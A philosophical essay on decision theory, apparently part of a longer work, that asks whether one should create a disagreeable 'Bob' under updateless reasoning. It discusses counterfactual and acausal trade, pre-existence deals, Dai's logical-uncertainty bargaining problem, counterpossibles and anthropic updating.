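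If the first premise is false, nothing you do can earn you a life in Bob's world. Let r be the probability that Bob creates you if you would create him, and s the probability that he creates you if you would refuse. The condition for joining becomes

q(r − s)(Y − X) > pX.

If Bob can't act on what you would do, for example because he would never create you or would create you regardless, then r equals s. The left side is then zero, and creating him only makes your own life worse. The premise doesn't require him to be infallible. With Y = 10, X = 3 and equal weights, r has to exceed s by more than 3/7, so trading with Bob is worthwhile if he judges both kinds of people correctly 75% of the time, but not if he does so only 70% of the time.

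GreaterWrong's *Acausal Trade* describes trade between two agents who may have no direct evidence of each other's existence. In Bob's case, you have good evidence that he doesn't exist, since you are deciding whether to create him. Someone who rejects the first premise for this reason can still trade with a distant stranger who may well be real. One reader gave a more specific reason for rejecting the premise, arguing that Bob's offer is incoherent because part of what makes him Bob is that you created him.

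The second premise specifies which worlds should count when you choose a policy. If you should first take into account that you exist and Bob doesn't, the worlds where he exists don't count, and q is zero. You then compare a life worth 10 with a life worth 7 and leave the machine alone, however reliable Bob is and however likely he was to exist.

You can reject this premise and still pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. You exist whichever way Omega's coin lands, so you could ignore the evidence of how it landed while still taking your own existence into account. That would require a rule that treats the two kinds of evidence differently, and Dai's theory has no such rule in its basic description of a choice. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks you to imagine that you are a decision algorithm that has to choose an output, with access to your own code and a string of data containing all your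 memories and observations. The fact that you exist and Bob doesn't seems to be just another part of that data.

The third premise is a matter of degree. If Bob's worlds have too little weight, you should refuse to create him, but you may still have reason to create somebody less unpleasant. With Y at 10, a Bob who makes your life worse by 3 needs worlds with at least 3/7 of the weight of yours, while one who makes it worse by 0.1 needs only about a hundredth. Even someone who thinks all such people are very improbable could therefore join a pact that requires almost no sacrifice. If the weights are zero, or if there is no sensible way to assign them, no pact of this kind is worth joining, however small the sacrifice. Some readers thought that Bob is much less likely than you, since a full description of him has to contain a description of you. One of them added that anyone who takes Bob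 seriously should also take seriously an Anti-Bob, who would create you only if you would *not* create Bob, but admitted that Anti-Bob is even less likely than Bob.

If you reject the fourth premise, you can't keep the zero in the table. Suppose that a person can't be better or worse off for existing. Then you can't subtract the value of never existing from Y − X in Bob's worlds, and the average for a refuser is meaningless because it includes a zero for those worlds. You could still compare the two policies in your own worlds, where you exist whatever you decide, but there creating Bob makes you worse off by X and gains you nothing. You would reach a similar result if existing could be good for you but never existing gave you no grounds for complaint or bargaining.

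Someone might still have a reason to trade even if existing doesn't benefit her. *You're in Newcomb's Box* mentions people who would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. HonoreDB, by contrast, prefers a universe with HonoreDB in it. Someone with this preference has a stake in Bob's worlds, just as she might want a favourite book to exist in worlds where she would never read it. If this stake is worth B, and the first three premises hold, she should create Bob when qB > pX. But she is then trading for the sort of world she prefers, and B may be much smaller than the value she places on the rest of her life now that she has it.

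The fifth premise could fail even if you accept everything else. If Y is 10 and creating Bob would make you worse off by 6, then at equal weights the pact gives you 4 and refusing gives you 5. You would refuse because the terms are bad, without denying that possible people can trade or that existing can be a benefit. Your neighbour, who finds Bob only half as irritating, could decide to create him using the same theory and the same prior.

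## Whether someone who does not exist can be a party to a trade

The first premise of the argument for creating Bob is that he can be a party to a trade and that what he would do depends on what you would do. Both claims look doubtful. Before Bob exists, you and he can't give each other anything, and he can't keep or break his word. People who think he can trade anyway usually have in mind an arrangement in which the two parties never deal with each other directly.

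### Four people and two scenarios

Owen Cotton-Barratt described this arrangement in March 2015, in the post that introduced *counterfactual trade*. Two agents, A and B, are in a scenario X. A can think of another scenario, Y, containing A′ and B′, who are very similar to A and B respectively. Y has to be salient to A, meaning that it stands out among the ways things could have gone, and X has to be salient to B′ in the same way. A also has to care about A′, and B′ about B. A and B′ can then trade. A does something for B, which B′ wants, and B′ does something for A′, which A wants.

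Suppose a burst pipe floods your friend's flat and you put her up for a month, though you don't expect her ever to repay you. You are A and she is B. In scenario Y the pipe burst in your flat instead, so A′ is a version of you with nowhere to sleep and B′ is a version of your friend with a spare room. When you say she would have done the same for you, you are talking about B′, not the friend staying with you. The parties to the bargain are therefore A and B′. A helps B and B′ helps A′, so neither party receives anything personally.

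This is why the definition requires each party to care about somebody in the other's scenario. If you don't care how things would have gone for you after a flood that never happened, B′ has nothing to offer you. The entry on acausal trade at GreaterWrong considers a similar doubt about whether anyone can care about beings she will never meet and who may not exist. It points out that people wish the long dead had not suffered, and worry about the reported destruction of an ancient artefact even when other reports say the story was made up. Some people get attached to fictional characters. So this kind of caring is possible, but it would have to be unusually strong to justify sharing your bathroom for a month.

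Salience is meant to make prediction easier. An agent who wants to trade with strangers she can't contact has to guess who they are and how they would act, which is extremely hard. If both sides naturally think of the same pair of scenarios, they have much less to guess. But you can't make yourself salient to anyone in another scenario. Stuart Armstrong's post *Acausal trade: being unusual*, also on GreaterWrong, stresses that such partners have only a statistical picture of who might be out there. If you are an unusual sort of being, you can't let them know that you exist. This isn't a problem with your friend's counterpart, who knows you well, but Bob would have to think of you out of all the people who never existed in his world.

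### Trading with a figment

The commenter Lumifer couldn't make sense of this. Lumifer argued that scenario Y doesn't exist, so B′ doesn't either, and asked how A could trade with a figment of A's imagination. Another commenter, evand, replied that in a trade each side gives the other something and the result is a net gain. In ordinary trade, evand said, each transfer is conditional on the other, whereas in acausal trade you help people who reason as you do because you believe this will benefit you in the long run, when others who reason that way help you. Lumifer suggested that anyone who receives things from a figment should probably see a psychotherapist, and accepted evand's account only if both traders are real.

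The objection has some force. If Y never took place, then B′ never helped anybody, so someone did a favour and got nothing in return. A defender has to either identify a return or explain why the trade doesn't need one.

B′ may be real, but somewhere else. Cotton-Barratt suggested that a large multiverse would contain many people very like you in many different situations, and that you can trade with them if you care how they fare. Being able to imagine such a person is then some evidence that she exists. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a theory of cooperation between agents in parts of a large universe that can't affect each other. It treats this cooperation as a bargaining problem in which the agents are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. An agent who cooperates gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are cooperating too,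 so all of them can gain.

To accept the multiverse reply, you have to believe in a universe large enough to contain the partner and care about people in it whom you will never meet. Lumifer pointed out that if you assume the other branches exist, the people in them aren't counterfactual. Another commenter, kokotajlod, liked the general idea but agreed that this would be a straightforward acausal trade with someone who exists. They are right, so the reply doesn't show that anyone can trade with a non-existent person.

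Treutlein's kind of cooperation doesn't give you a reason to create Bob, either. In Bob's case, you care only about how well your own life goes. If another Bob in a distant region creates someone like you, she gets a life there, while you have to live with the Bob you created here. You gain nothing unless you count her life as your own. Treutlein presents this cooperation as a consideration for altruists, who don't face this problem because they can value good lives wherever they occur.

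Cotton-Barratt also suggested that you could treat the imagined friend as a partner because this is a practical way of trading with real people who do the same. You can rarely work out which favours will eventually benefit you, but you can ask yourself whether she would have done the same for you, and the answer is usually a decent guide. A commenter, Bobertron, explained that you may really be in trouble one day, and your friend will probably be similar enough to the one you imagined that she will help you. This is more likely the better you know her. Lumifer thought this was a remarkably convoluted way to describe helping a member of your in-group.

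The problem with this reply is that all the benefits come from real people. If your friend is emigrating tomorrow and nobody else will ever hear what you did, you might still help her out of kindness, but you can't expect to benefit from the habit this time. Nobody will treat you better for having created Bob either, and your neighbours would probably treat you worse, since they would have to live with him too. Rules of thumb are useful when the calculation is too hard, but the calculation about Bob takes only a few lines.

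An updateless chooser can agree with Lumifer that B′ is a figment and that nothing comes back, because she judges policies only by the prior. GreaterWrong illustrates this with two programs, T and S. T's goals require a lot of time and S's require a lot of space, and neither program knows what environment it will run in. Suppose each program is equally likely to be the one that runs, and its environment is equally likely to be rich in time or in space. Whichever program is running can pursue its own goals or run the other program instead. T scores 10 in a time-rich environment and 1 in a space-rich one, and S the reverse. If neither ever runs the other, T averages (10 + 1)/4 = 2.75 over the four cases. If each runs the other in the environment that suits the other, T averages (10 + 10)/4 = 5. So the best program for T's goals is one that runs S in space-rich environments, provided that S's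 program likewise runs T in time-rich ones.

In any one case, only one of the programs runs at first, and it doesn't need to meet the other or receive anything from it. The other side doesn't even need a mind. *You're in Newcomb's Box* asks whether you would refuse to negotiate with a physical law that filled the boxes.

This reply applies to Bob, but it makes the first premise depend heavily on the second, that worlds you know to be unreal still count when you choose a policy. If they don't count, it makes no difference whether Bob can be a party to a trade. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also denies that a policy is rational just because the people who follow it fare better. Accepting the reply also means giving up any suggestion that you owe Bob something. If you leave the machine alone, you haven't cheated him or broken a promise, but only followed a policy with a lower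 average.

### Which way of changing places

You can't say what your partner would have done until you specify the scenario. Another commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post, gjm, imagined a white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States wondering how to treat his slaves. He might ask how they would treat him if their positions were reversed. But the society that made him an owner and them slaves was so one-sided that there is no plausible way to swap their positions without making them all utterly different people.

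Cotton-Barratt agreed that this counterfactual, like many others, is underspecified. He thought that people would therefore be less confident of having a trading partner, and would want to gain more relative to what they gave up. He added that the reversal doesn't have to be exact, since the owner could trade with a hypothetical version of one of his slaves who had power over him in some other way.

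Being less confident makes sense when there is a fact you can't find out, but here there may be no such fact. If the enslaved man had been born into the planter's family, he would probably have had the planter's habits and treated slaves no better. If he had seized the estate in a revolt, with all his memories, he might have been merciful or vengeful. The phrase "if our positions were reversed" fits both scenarios, which have different answers. An owner who wants an excuse can pick a scenario in which the other man would have whipped him, and conclude that he has no reason to be kind.

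Changing places with your friend is easier to imagine, because you only have to picture the burst pipe in your flat instead of hers. Bob's case is harder than the slaveowner's. We know that you never existed in his world, but we don't know what happened instead, and the possibilities are endless. Bob has a machine and likes to bargain in some of them, but neither is true in others.

### Bob in a world without you

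The reader who called Bob's offer incoherent thought no such world could exist, because Bob wouldn't be Bob if you hadn't created him. Another reader replied that updateless reasoning covers every universe a computer could in principle generate. If your brain can simulate Bob roughly, some of those universes should contain a more complete version of him who fits the description.

The two readers disagree about what makes someone Bob. The first thinks it is partly his origin, and the second thinks it is whether he fits a description. Many philosophers think that a person's origin is essential to them, so that you could have had a different job but not different parents. If they are right, this is at least as much of a problem for Bob's side of the bargain, because he is supposed to create *you* in a world where your parents never had you. Whoever comes out of his machine has the wrong origin,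 so she isn't you, however closely she resembles you, and you would be putting up with Bob for someone else's sake.

If fitting a description is enough, then the person Bob creates can be you, and Bob can exist without you having made him. The bargain is coherent, but no longer with anyone in particular, because you have only imagined a jerk who would create you on certain terms, and countless people could fit that description. One participant in the discussion asked whether you should then make the same deal with every being sufficiently like Bob.

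### What an absent person would do

Even if Bob could exist without you, his conduct has to depend on yours, but this doesn't obviously require both of you to be real. If the factory had never built the second of Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators, it would still be true that a working calculator in its place would have given the same answer as the first. Likewise, if Bob would have used your decision procedure, there is a fact about what he would have done, and it matches what you do. That procedure is much smaller than your whole mind, as *Notes on "Can you control the past?"* points out, so a jerk could have the same one.

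If you make someone up, you also make up how they decide. You could imagine that Marta, a lighthouse keeper, would row out to save you if and only if you would have saved her, or that she saves only people who would have let her drown. Whichever you imagine is true of her, but it gives you no reason to act, because you chose it arbitrarily. The same is true of Bob while he is only a character in a thought experiment. If a specific event had nearly produced him, and you had evidence about how he would have reasoned, you could be wrong about him, and a trade could depend on what he would have decided.

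Instead of sharing your procedure, Bob might forecast what you would do. Omega could do this in counterfactual mugging because you exist whichever way the coin falls. But you don't exist in Bob's world, so he couldn't study you or ask anyone about you. He would have to imagine you in enough detail to work out what you would do with the machine. Kokotajlod doubted that humans could manage counterfactual trade, because trade needs some way to enforce agreements. Two AIs might simulate each other and see that each had modified itself to keep the bargain, but people can't do this.

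### A contract nobody made

Political philosophers have a similar argument about hypothetical agreements. John Rawls asked what principles of justice people would agree on if they did not know their own talents, tastes and ambitions. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin grants for the sake of argument that they would choose Rawls's principles. But he denies that this alone makes it fair to enforce those principles on anyone, because a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

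Dworkin gives the example of a poker game in which the players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. You suggest throwing the hand in, and I refuse because I know I am going to win. You could say that I would have agreed if someone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin replies that your real argument is that the suggestion is fair and sensible, and that my imaginary agreement adds nothing to it. He does think hypothetical consent can matter when a doctor gives blood to an unconscious man, because it shows what the man's will was at the time and in those circumstances. But you are conscious when you face Omega's machine, and can say for yourself that you don't want Bob.

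Dworkin also distinguishes between antecedent and actual interest. It is in your antecedent interest to bet on the horse with the best odds, even if it loses, and in your actual interest to bet on the winner, even if the bet was silly when you made it. Before a race, selling your ticket on a longshot for twice what you paid might be in your antecedent interest. It doesn't follow that I can fairly take it from you for that price when the longshot is about to win. Similarly, paying Omega after the coin has landed tails is in your antecedent interest but not your actual interest.

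However, Dworkin asks whether it is fair to hold you to a deal, whereas an updateless chooser asks which policy serves her best, and these questions can have different answers. In another of his examples, you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but nobody offered, and on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. To put numbers on this, suppose that on Monday you thought it had a 1 in 20 chance of being worth $1,000 and was otherwise worthless. Selling would have been a good deal, since the painting's expected value was only $50. Dworkin says that a court can't fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. An updateless chooser can agree that she has no reason to sell, because nothing she would have received in any other situation depends on her selling it now.

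Now suppose the buyer would have given you $100 for the painting if it had turned out to be worthless, but only if he predicted that you would sell him a valuable one at the same price. The policy of selling brings in $100 either way, and the policy of keeping the painting is still worth $50 on average. So an updateless chooser sells him a $1,000 painting for $100. She does it because selling is the better policy on average, not because she would have agreed to the deal, and she would do the same if a physical law, rather than a buyer, determined the payment. Dworkin's argument therefore doesn't refute her, though it does refute anyone who says you owe Bob because you would both have accepted his terms.

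Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls Dworkin's point the "standard indictment" of theories based on hypothetical consent, and argues that it applies to fewer of them than people think. Nobody thinks you must consent to a rule against harming people unnecessarily before it binds you. So someone can use an imaginary agreement to work out what morality requires, even though it isn't binding in the way a real one is. Dworkin uses hypothetical reasoning in his own theory of justice, according to Clayton (2015) in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*. But Stark's defence doesn't help someone who claims to have a trade with Bob, because agreeing to a trade is what normally binds you to it. Stark also distinguishes hypothetical consent from actual consent about hypothetical circumstances, such as agreeing to drive a friend to the airport if her car is still being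 repaired. Similarly, if you and your friend once promised to take each other in after a flood, you made a real agreement.

### Partners who could not have existed

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* uses a digit of pi, which, unlike the result of a coin toss, couldn't have been different. You wake up as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Omega tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that it has therefore put you in control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put a staple maximiser in control. You check the digit yourself and confirm that it is odd.

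A staple maximiser then asks you to hand over the universe. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted to commit to swapping control, since a half chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is better than a half chance of 10¹⁰. The staple maximiser is real, but it could only give you control in return in a world where the digit is even, and no such world is possible. If you accept its argument, how far should you take it? Dai asks what deal you would have made if you hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2.

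One participant in the discussion first thought that you should keep control of the universe, because the other side has nothing to offer an agent who already knows the digit. You learn which of two possible situations you are in when you observe a coin, but calculating a digit shows that the other situation was never possible. Dai then asked whether you wouldn't replace yourself with a machine that would hand over control, if Omega told you about the arrangement and let you do so before you could compute the digit. The participant went back and forth and ended up unsure what to do, and Dai admitted to being similarly unsure.

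Someone else tried to settle the matter by treating it as a bet. Suppose an AI that can't yet compute the digit has to write a program that will face counterfactual mugging, with the digit in place of the coin. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays. Making it pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd, and an AI that considers both equally likely should accept. But if Omega asks the program to pay, the digit must be odd. The person who proposed the argument at first thought this objection refuted it, then decided it didn't. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which discusses a variant of Dai's problem, says an agent too limited to compute the digit should agree to pay.

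Someone who hasn't computed the digit could also act as a middleman. Suppose Omega pays $1,000 if the digit is even, but only if it predicts that you would pay $1 if it is odd. Call the agent who has proved that it is odd A, and the one who would have proved that it is even B. A knows that B can't exist, so B has nothing to offer A. Now suppose a third agent, C, thinks that A and B are equally likely to exist, and that A and B both know about C. B would give C $100 of the prize for arranging the deal. This is worth $50 to C on average, so C can afford to do A a favour worth $2 in return for A paying Omega $1. A comes out $1 ahead, and C gets nothing back for the favour because B doesn't exist, though the bet was reasonable given what C knew.

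So A can do something that B would have wanted without believing that B could exist. But A is trading only with C, who is real and gives A something in return. C has a reason to make the arrangement only while ignorant of the digit, because after computing it, C would know that B's $100 will never arrive. In a special case, C is you before you computed the digit. You and your earlier self have the same goals, which should make negotiating easier, but your earlier self has nothing to pay you with that you don't already have.

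All these arguments assume that we can say what B would do. On the usual account of counterfactuals, "if p had been true, q would have been true" is true if q holds in the closest possible worlds where p does. If p is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the statement is true by default. It is then true both that B would keep the bargain and that B would break it. Philosophers call statements with impossible suppositions counterpossibles, and anyone who wants some of them to be false needs a different account. Logicians are still working on one, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

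Functional decision theory seems to need such an account even for Newcomb's problem, because it relies on what would happen if your decision procedure had a different output. If the procedure is a mathematical function, a different output is impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try to build a decision theory that can handle this, first with graphical models and then with proof search. Causal theorists have related difficulties with deterministic laws of nature, and *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers impossible worlds as one of two remedies.

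The problem may be less general than it looks. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Kocurek notes that "your decision procedure" can mean either the function you actually use or whichever function you would be using. The function you actually use couldn't have had a different output, but you could have used a different function. Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, argues that the second reading is enough for most people, since they don't know exactly how they decide. You need impossible suppositions only if you are certain which function you use and would stay certain whatever it recommended. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might be in this position, as might a philosopher completely convinced by one decision theory.

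Kocurek thinks an agent can imagine something impossible without breaking the laws of probability. Schwarz had worried that doing so could make both a statement and its negation certain. Kocurek replies that an agent can imagine a contradiction by giving a word like "not" a different meaning, while the theorist who describes her credences keeps using it in the ordinary way. More generally, you can reason about an impossible supposition by reinterpreting its words and asking what would then be true. He admits that this isn't a complete theory, because which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context.

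The staple maximiser's argument needs this second method, because you have to imagine a different digit, not a different decision procedure. You could let "pi" stand for some other number whose millionth digit is even, and work out what a staple maximiser would do in the universe that Omega would then have made. If it reasons as you do, perhaps it would have handed control to you. But this doesn't give you a reason to sacrifice 10¹⁰ real paperclips unless you still assign a probability of one half to the digit being even after checking that it is odd.

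## Whether to honour a deal you could only have made before you existed

Anyone who keeps that half after checking the digit is acting as the second premise of the argument for Bob requires. That premise requires you to count worlds you know aren't actual, including ones where you never exist unless someone like Bob creates you. The usual reason for counting them is that you would have agreed to a bargain covering all the worlds before you knew which one was actual. In Bob's case this would have to be a pre-existence deal, made by possible agents before anything settled which of them would exist, but nobody was there to make it.

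### Insurance that arrives too late

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Universal utility, or selling non-existence insurance too late* (2017) that an existing agent gains nothing by committing to a deal with agents who don't exist. He doesn't reject updateless reasoning in general, and describes his *Anthropic decision theory* as a version of updateless decision theory for problems about one's place among observers.

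He begins with the reasons an agent might have for changing its decision theory. A causal theorist who expects to meet Omega can see that she will leave with less money than people who take one box, so she has reason to become someone who takes one. But her change is flawed. She leaves box A behind if Omega makes its forecast after the change, but takes both boxes if Omega made it before, because she thinks her change came too late to affect it. An agent who recognises that even the earlier forecast depends on her decision would take one box in both cases. Both agents change because they expect to profit, given what they know at the time.

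The same motive applies to counterfactual mugging if you think about it in advance. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth $4,950, so Armstrong expects any reasonable agent to commit early. But if you first hear of the game when Omega tells you that the coin fell tails, you can no longer profit by paying. Armstrong says that you were lucky and have no reason to undo your luck.

Armstrong also replaces the coin with a multiplication, so that Omega asks for the money because 17 × 19 is 323. You may not know for a second or two whether it is, but Armstrong thinks you should obviously work out the product rather than hurry to commit yourself while you are still ignorant. He says the same about facts you can recall with a little effort, such as details of your favourite television show.

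Most agents have time to commit to a deal before the coin toss that affects them, but an agent that doesn't exist yet can't. Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that there was a 50-50 chance you would have been born as someone else, with radically different and stupid values V′ instead of your values V. Should you now do something for V′ because the other person would have done something for V?

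Suppose, for example, that V is a love of music and V′ is a desire for as many concrete bollards as possible. Whoever is born gets 100 units of resources, and spending x units on a goal achieves √x of it. If you spend everything on music, music gets 10 in your world and nothing in the other, an average of 5. If each of you would give half to the other's goal, music gets about 7.07 in both worlds. Someone who cared about music and didn't know which of you would be born should accept the deal. But you already exist. Honouring the deal reduces music from 10 to about 7.07 in your world, and the music you would get in return is in a world that never came about.

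This was also true at every earlier moment of your life. By the time you could consider the deal, you already existed and had V, so committing to it would have meant a certain loss of 2.93. The deal is good value as insurance, but only people who turned out not to need that insurance are able to make it.

You could object that you existed before you had your values, since you might have grown up to love bollards if the hospital had sent you home with another family. But a baby can't commit to anything and has no love of music to protect. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on whether anyone with values V was ever in doubt about whether a person with those values would exist, not on when your body came into existence.

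Armstrong allows that an ideal functional decision theorist might have some abstract reason to honour the deal, but one who refused would never gain by changing her mind. Humans aren't ideal functional decision theorists, so he concludes that neither we nor the agents we create have to honour such deals.

### When the deal would still pay

Armstrong makes an exception if you might be a simulation. Suppose that before you and your trading partner existed, someone simulated you both and let the simulations negotiate. Your simulation profits from a deal, though you never do. If you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person, agreeing may be sensible.

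Suppose, in the music example, that the simulation's answer determines whether the bollard-lover would share, and the real person's answer determines whether she herself shares. If she is the simulation, agreeing gives music a 50% chance of 7.07, which is worth about 3.54. If she is the real person, agreeing loses 2.93. Even if she treats these as two separate decisions, she should agree when she is more than about 45% likely to be the simulation.

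Armstrong once argued that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates you or forecasts your choice in some other way, but by 2017 he thought this was wrong. A predictor who predicts your answer from a blueprint gives you no reason to suspect that you are in a negotiation.

Honouring the deal might also be worthwhile if a large network of agents had committed themselves to such deals and enforced them. If they would reduce music by more than 2.93 whenever you refused, you should share your resources. But your reason would be your real neighbours' enforcement, and you would have the same reason if they enforced a completely arbitrary rule.

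Armstrong's last exception is for modal realists, who believe that all possible worlds are real, if they also care what happens in the worlds where they never existed. They have a reason to make such deals, but he classes this as ordinary acausal trade because he sees no philosophical difference between another real world and a part of our own that we can't affect. In all three exceptions, somebody real gains by agreeing, unlike in Bob's pact as described.

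### Who you would have been

Omega's statement that you might have been born as someone else is puzzling if you take it literally. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) quotes a woman who finds it fascinating to speculate about who we would have been if our parents had married other people. He thinks she has overlooked the answer, which is "No one".

Parfit claims that if your parents hadn't conceived you within a month of the time they did, you would in fact never have existed. He surveys rival views of what makes someone a particular person, including views on which Kant could have had different parents, and argues that all the plausible ones support this claim. He rejects the view that each person is a soul with no distinctive features, on which Kant might have been Parfit without anyone noticing the difference. You would need something like that view to say that you might have been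 the bollard-lover. Without it, the bollard-lover would have been a different person, born instead of you.

It is hard to defend pre-existence deals with a thought experiment like Rawls's, because each of Rawls's parties, however little they know, will turn out to be somebody. Parfit also denies that people choosing principles can suppose that they may never exist. You can imagine a history without you in it, but you can't seriously wonder whether the actual history is like that, because you have to exist to wonder about it.

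An updateless theorist can reply that a prior doesn't have to belong to anyone. It is a set of weights on possible worlds, and you can calculate the weighted sum today, including worlds where you don't exist. This avoids Parfit's difficulty, but it also removes what made the deal attractive, which was that you seemed to be agreeing to it before you knew how things would turn out. Only a calculation is left, and someone still has to explain why you should act on it.

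### Why a birth should differ from a coin

Updateless theorists think they can explain this, because they never relied on anyone having agreed to anything. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, they pay even though they had no chance to commit before the toss. They argue that if you don't have to honour a deal about your birth because you had no chance to make it, you don't have to pay Omega either. And if you should pay Omega even after learning that the coin fell tails, they see no reason why learning that you exist should make a difference.

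Armstrong has a consistent answer, since he refuses to pay Omega in that situation too. But his position has an odd consequence. Suppose two sisters think exactly alike, except that one read about counterfactual mugging on Monday and committed herself to paying, while the other planned to read about it on Wednesday. On Tuesday, a coin falls tails, and Omega asks each of them for $100. The first sister pays and the second keeps her money, although they agree about every question in decision theory. An updateless theorist would say that the second sister should do what she would have committed to if she had read about it sooner. Armstrong could reply that people who have signed contracts often have to pay when people who merely would have signed don't.

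Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the reasoning people use to correct for their own position as observers applies to any set of things when you are uncertain how one of them was selected. If so, learning that you exist is not a special kind of evidence just because it is about an observer. This helps the updateless theorist only against people who treat learning that they exist differently from learning how a coin landed. It doesn't show that you should ignore either kind of evidence, because someone who updates on both also treats them alike.

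You could still compromise by counting only the outcomes in which you exist, which lets you pay Omega and leave Bob's machine alone. The table compares this rule with Armstrong's position and full updateless choice, assuming that the stakes favour the deal in every case and none of Armstrong's exceptions applies.

| Case | Armstrong | Count only outcomes where you exist | Count every outcome in the prior |
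|---|---|---|---|
| Omega will toss the coin tomorrow | Commit yourself now | Pay | Pay |
| Omega tossed it yesterday, and you learn of the game and the result together | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| As above, but Omega tossed it before your birth, and you would have existed either way | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| The coin decided whether you or someone with V′ would exist | Refuse | Refuse | Honour the deal |

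Under the compromise, you pay in the third case even though nobody could have made the commitment for you. Parfit's point about conception makes this hard to apply. If a coin tossed a year before your birth had made your father late for dinner, your parents would probably have had a different child. Whether you should pay Omega would then depend on whether the toss delayed your father, which seems irrelevant to whether paying is a good policy.

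Full updateless choice avoids that problem, but it has less support here than it does with coins. In the version where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, someone who always pays comes out ahead in every outcome, so even a person who cares only about the actual world can see the attraction of being updateless. Pre-existence deals have no such version, so only someone who already thinks unreal worlds matter can see any advantage in them. The music-lover loses 2.93 if she is born, the bollard-lover loses the same if he is, and neither gets anything back in the world where the decision is made. The same is true of Bob's pact.

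### How much you would have to forget

The staple maximiser in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* also appeals to a deal that nobody made. As the paperclip maximiser, you may never have had a chance to commit to it before you learned the digit. But if the staple maximiser is wrong and you should refuse to hand over the universe, Dai asks whether you should also have refused to swap control before you knew the digit.

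Before anyone knows the digit, swapping is ten billion times better than refusing. If the two maximisers can calculate the digit before deciding, and therefore refuse to swap, they lose this advantage whether the digit is odd or even. One participant in the discussion thought this couldn't be right, because it shouldn't be possible for learning a fact to leave you worse off whatever the fact turns out to be.

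The same participant had suggested that you should forget only the information the parties don't share. In counterfactual mugging this is a single bit, the result of the toss. You work out the strategy both versions of you would choose without that bit, then put it back to see what the strategy requires of you. Nobody has to have existed before the toss, because the parties only need to be able to reason from the same information now. But both maximisers can calculate the digit of pi, so they don't forget it, and the paperclip maximiser keeps the universe. The participant later lost confidence in this answer.

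Applied to births, this test gives the opposite result from Armstrong's argument. The music-lover knows that she was born, and the bollard-lover would have known that he was, so this is the information they don't share. If they set it aside, they should make the deal. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that the insurance comes too late, since it makes the timing irrelevant. It doesn't answer the complaint that the deal is unprofitable, because once the music-lover takes her own birth into account again, she knows that the other party doesn't exist.

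Another suggestion in the discussion was to go back to the first moment when somebody could have chosen the policy, which for an artificial agent is when its programmer was writing it. A programmer who wanted paperclips and couldn't calculate the digit would have built the paperclip maximiser to hand over the universe. A machine that finds itself refusing could conclude that its designers were foolish but lucky, and that it ought to design its successors more carefully. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives similar advice to programmers who can't yet calculate a digit.

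A reader of that essay pointed out a case where such advice fails. If the toss depended on something as simple as whether 1 = 1, nobody would have committed to paying, because they would already have known the answer. This suggests replying to Dai's question about 1 + 1 = 2 that you should only go back to ignorance that someone really had. By that standard, your existence is even easier to know than a digit of pi, because you have never doubted it. Your parents once didn't know whether you would exist, but they weren't choosing a policy on behalf of your values, since they didn't know what those would be.

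One reader thought the answer depended on how Omega picked the question. If it used a quantum coin to choose one of the first 84 digits of pi and then checked whether that digit was odd, you should cooperate. If it went looking for an odd digit, you would also have to ask why it wanted an odd one. A defender of deals about births has a similar problem, because they need to know what process chose between you and the other person before they can say the chances were equal.

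Dai also describes two people jointly building an AI who must decide how much weight to give each person's goals. They could fix the weights now, knowing that these will probably look wrong once they learn how powerful the AI is, or let the AI work out a bargain later. Both options are ordinary bargaining, since both people exist and their ignorance is real. The staple maximiser's reasoning suggests a third option, in which they pretend to know even less than they do, just as anyone who honours a pre-existence deal pretends not to know whether she was born.

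### Updating on your own existence

A separate debate concerns what you should believe when you learn that you exist. Anthony DiGiovanni discusses three rules in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). Under the self-indication assumption, you favour a possible world in proportion to the number of its observers who have your evidence. Under the version of the self-sampling assumption he considers, you favour it in proportion to the fraction of its observers who do. Under the most cautious rule, you rule out only the worlds in which nobody has your evidence.

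For example, suppose you are one of ten people in a room. God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one of you at random if it lands heads, or on all of you if it lands tails. You find you have a red jacket. By either of the first two rules, you should now think tails is ten times as likely as heads, but by the most cautious rule, the odds are still even.

None of these rules helps Bob. In a world that starts with only him, nobody is standing next to a machine and remembering a life without him, so even on the most cautious rule you should give that world a probability of zero. To keep it in the calculation, you have to choose using probabilities you no longer hold. DiGiovanni notes that if you follow an updateless version of evidential decision theory, it makes no difference which of the rules you use for your beliefs.

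Still, if updating on your existence led to bad choices, that might be a reason not to do it. The main evidence that it does is a pair of bets based on the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin without showing Beauty the result, and offer her a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. She accepts, since it is worth $1.50 on average. They put her to sleep and wake her on Monday if the coin landed heads, or on both Monday and Tuesday if it landed tails. On Tuesday, she doesn't remember waking on Monday. Each time she wakes, they offer her a second bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

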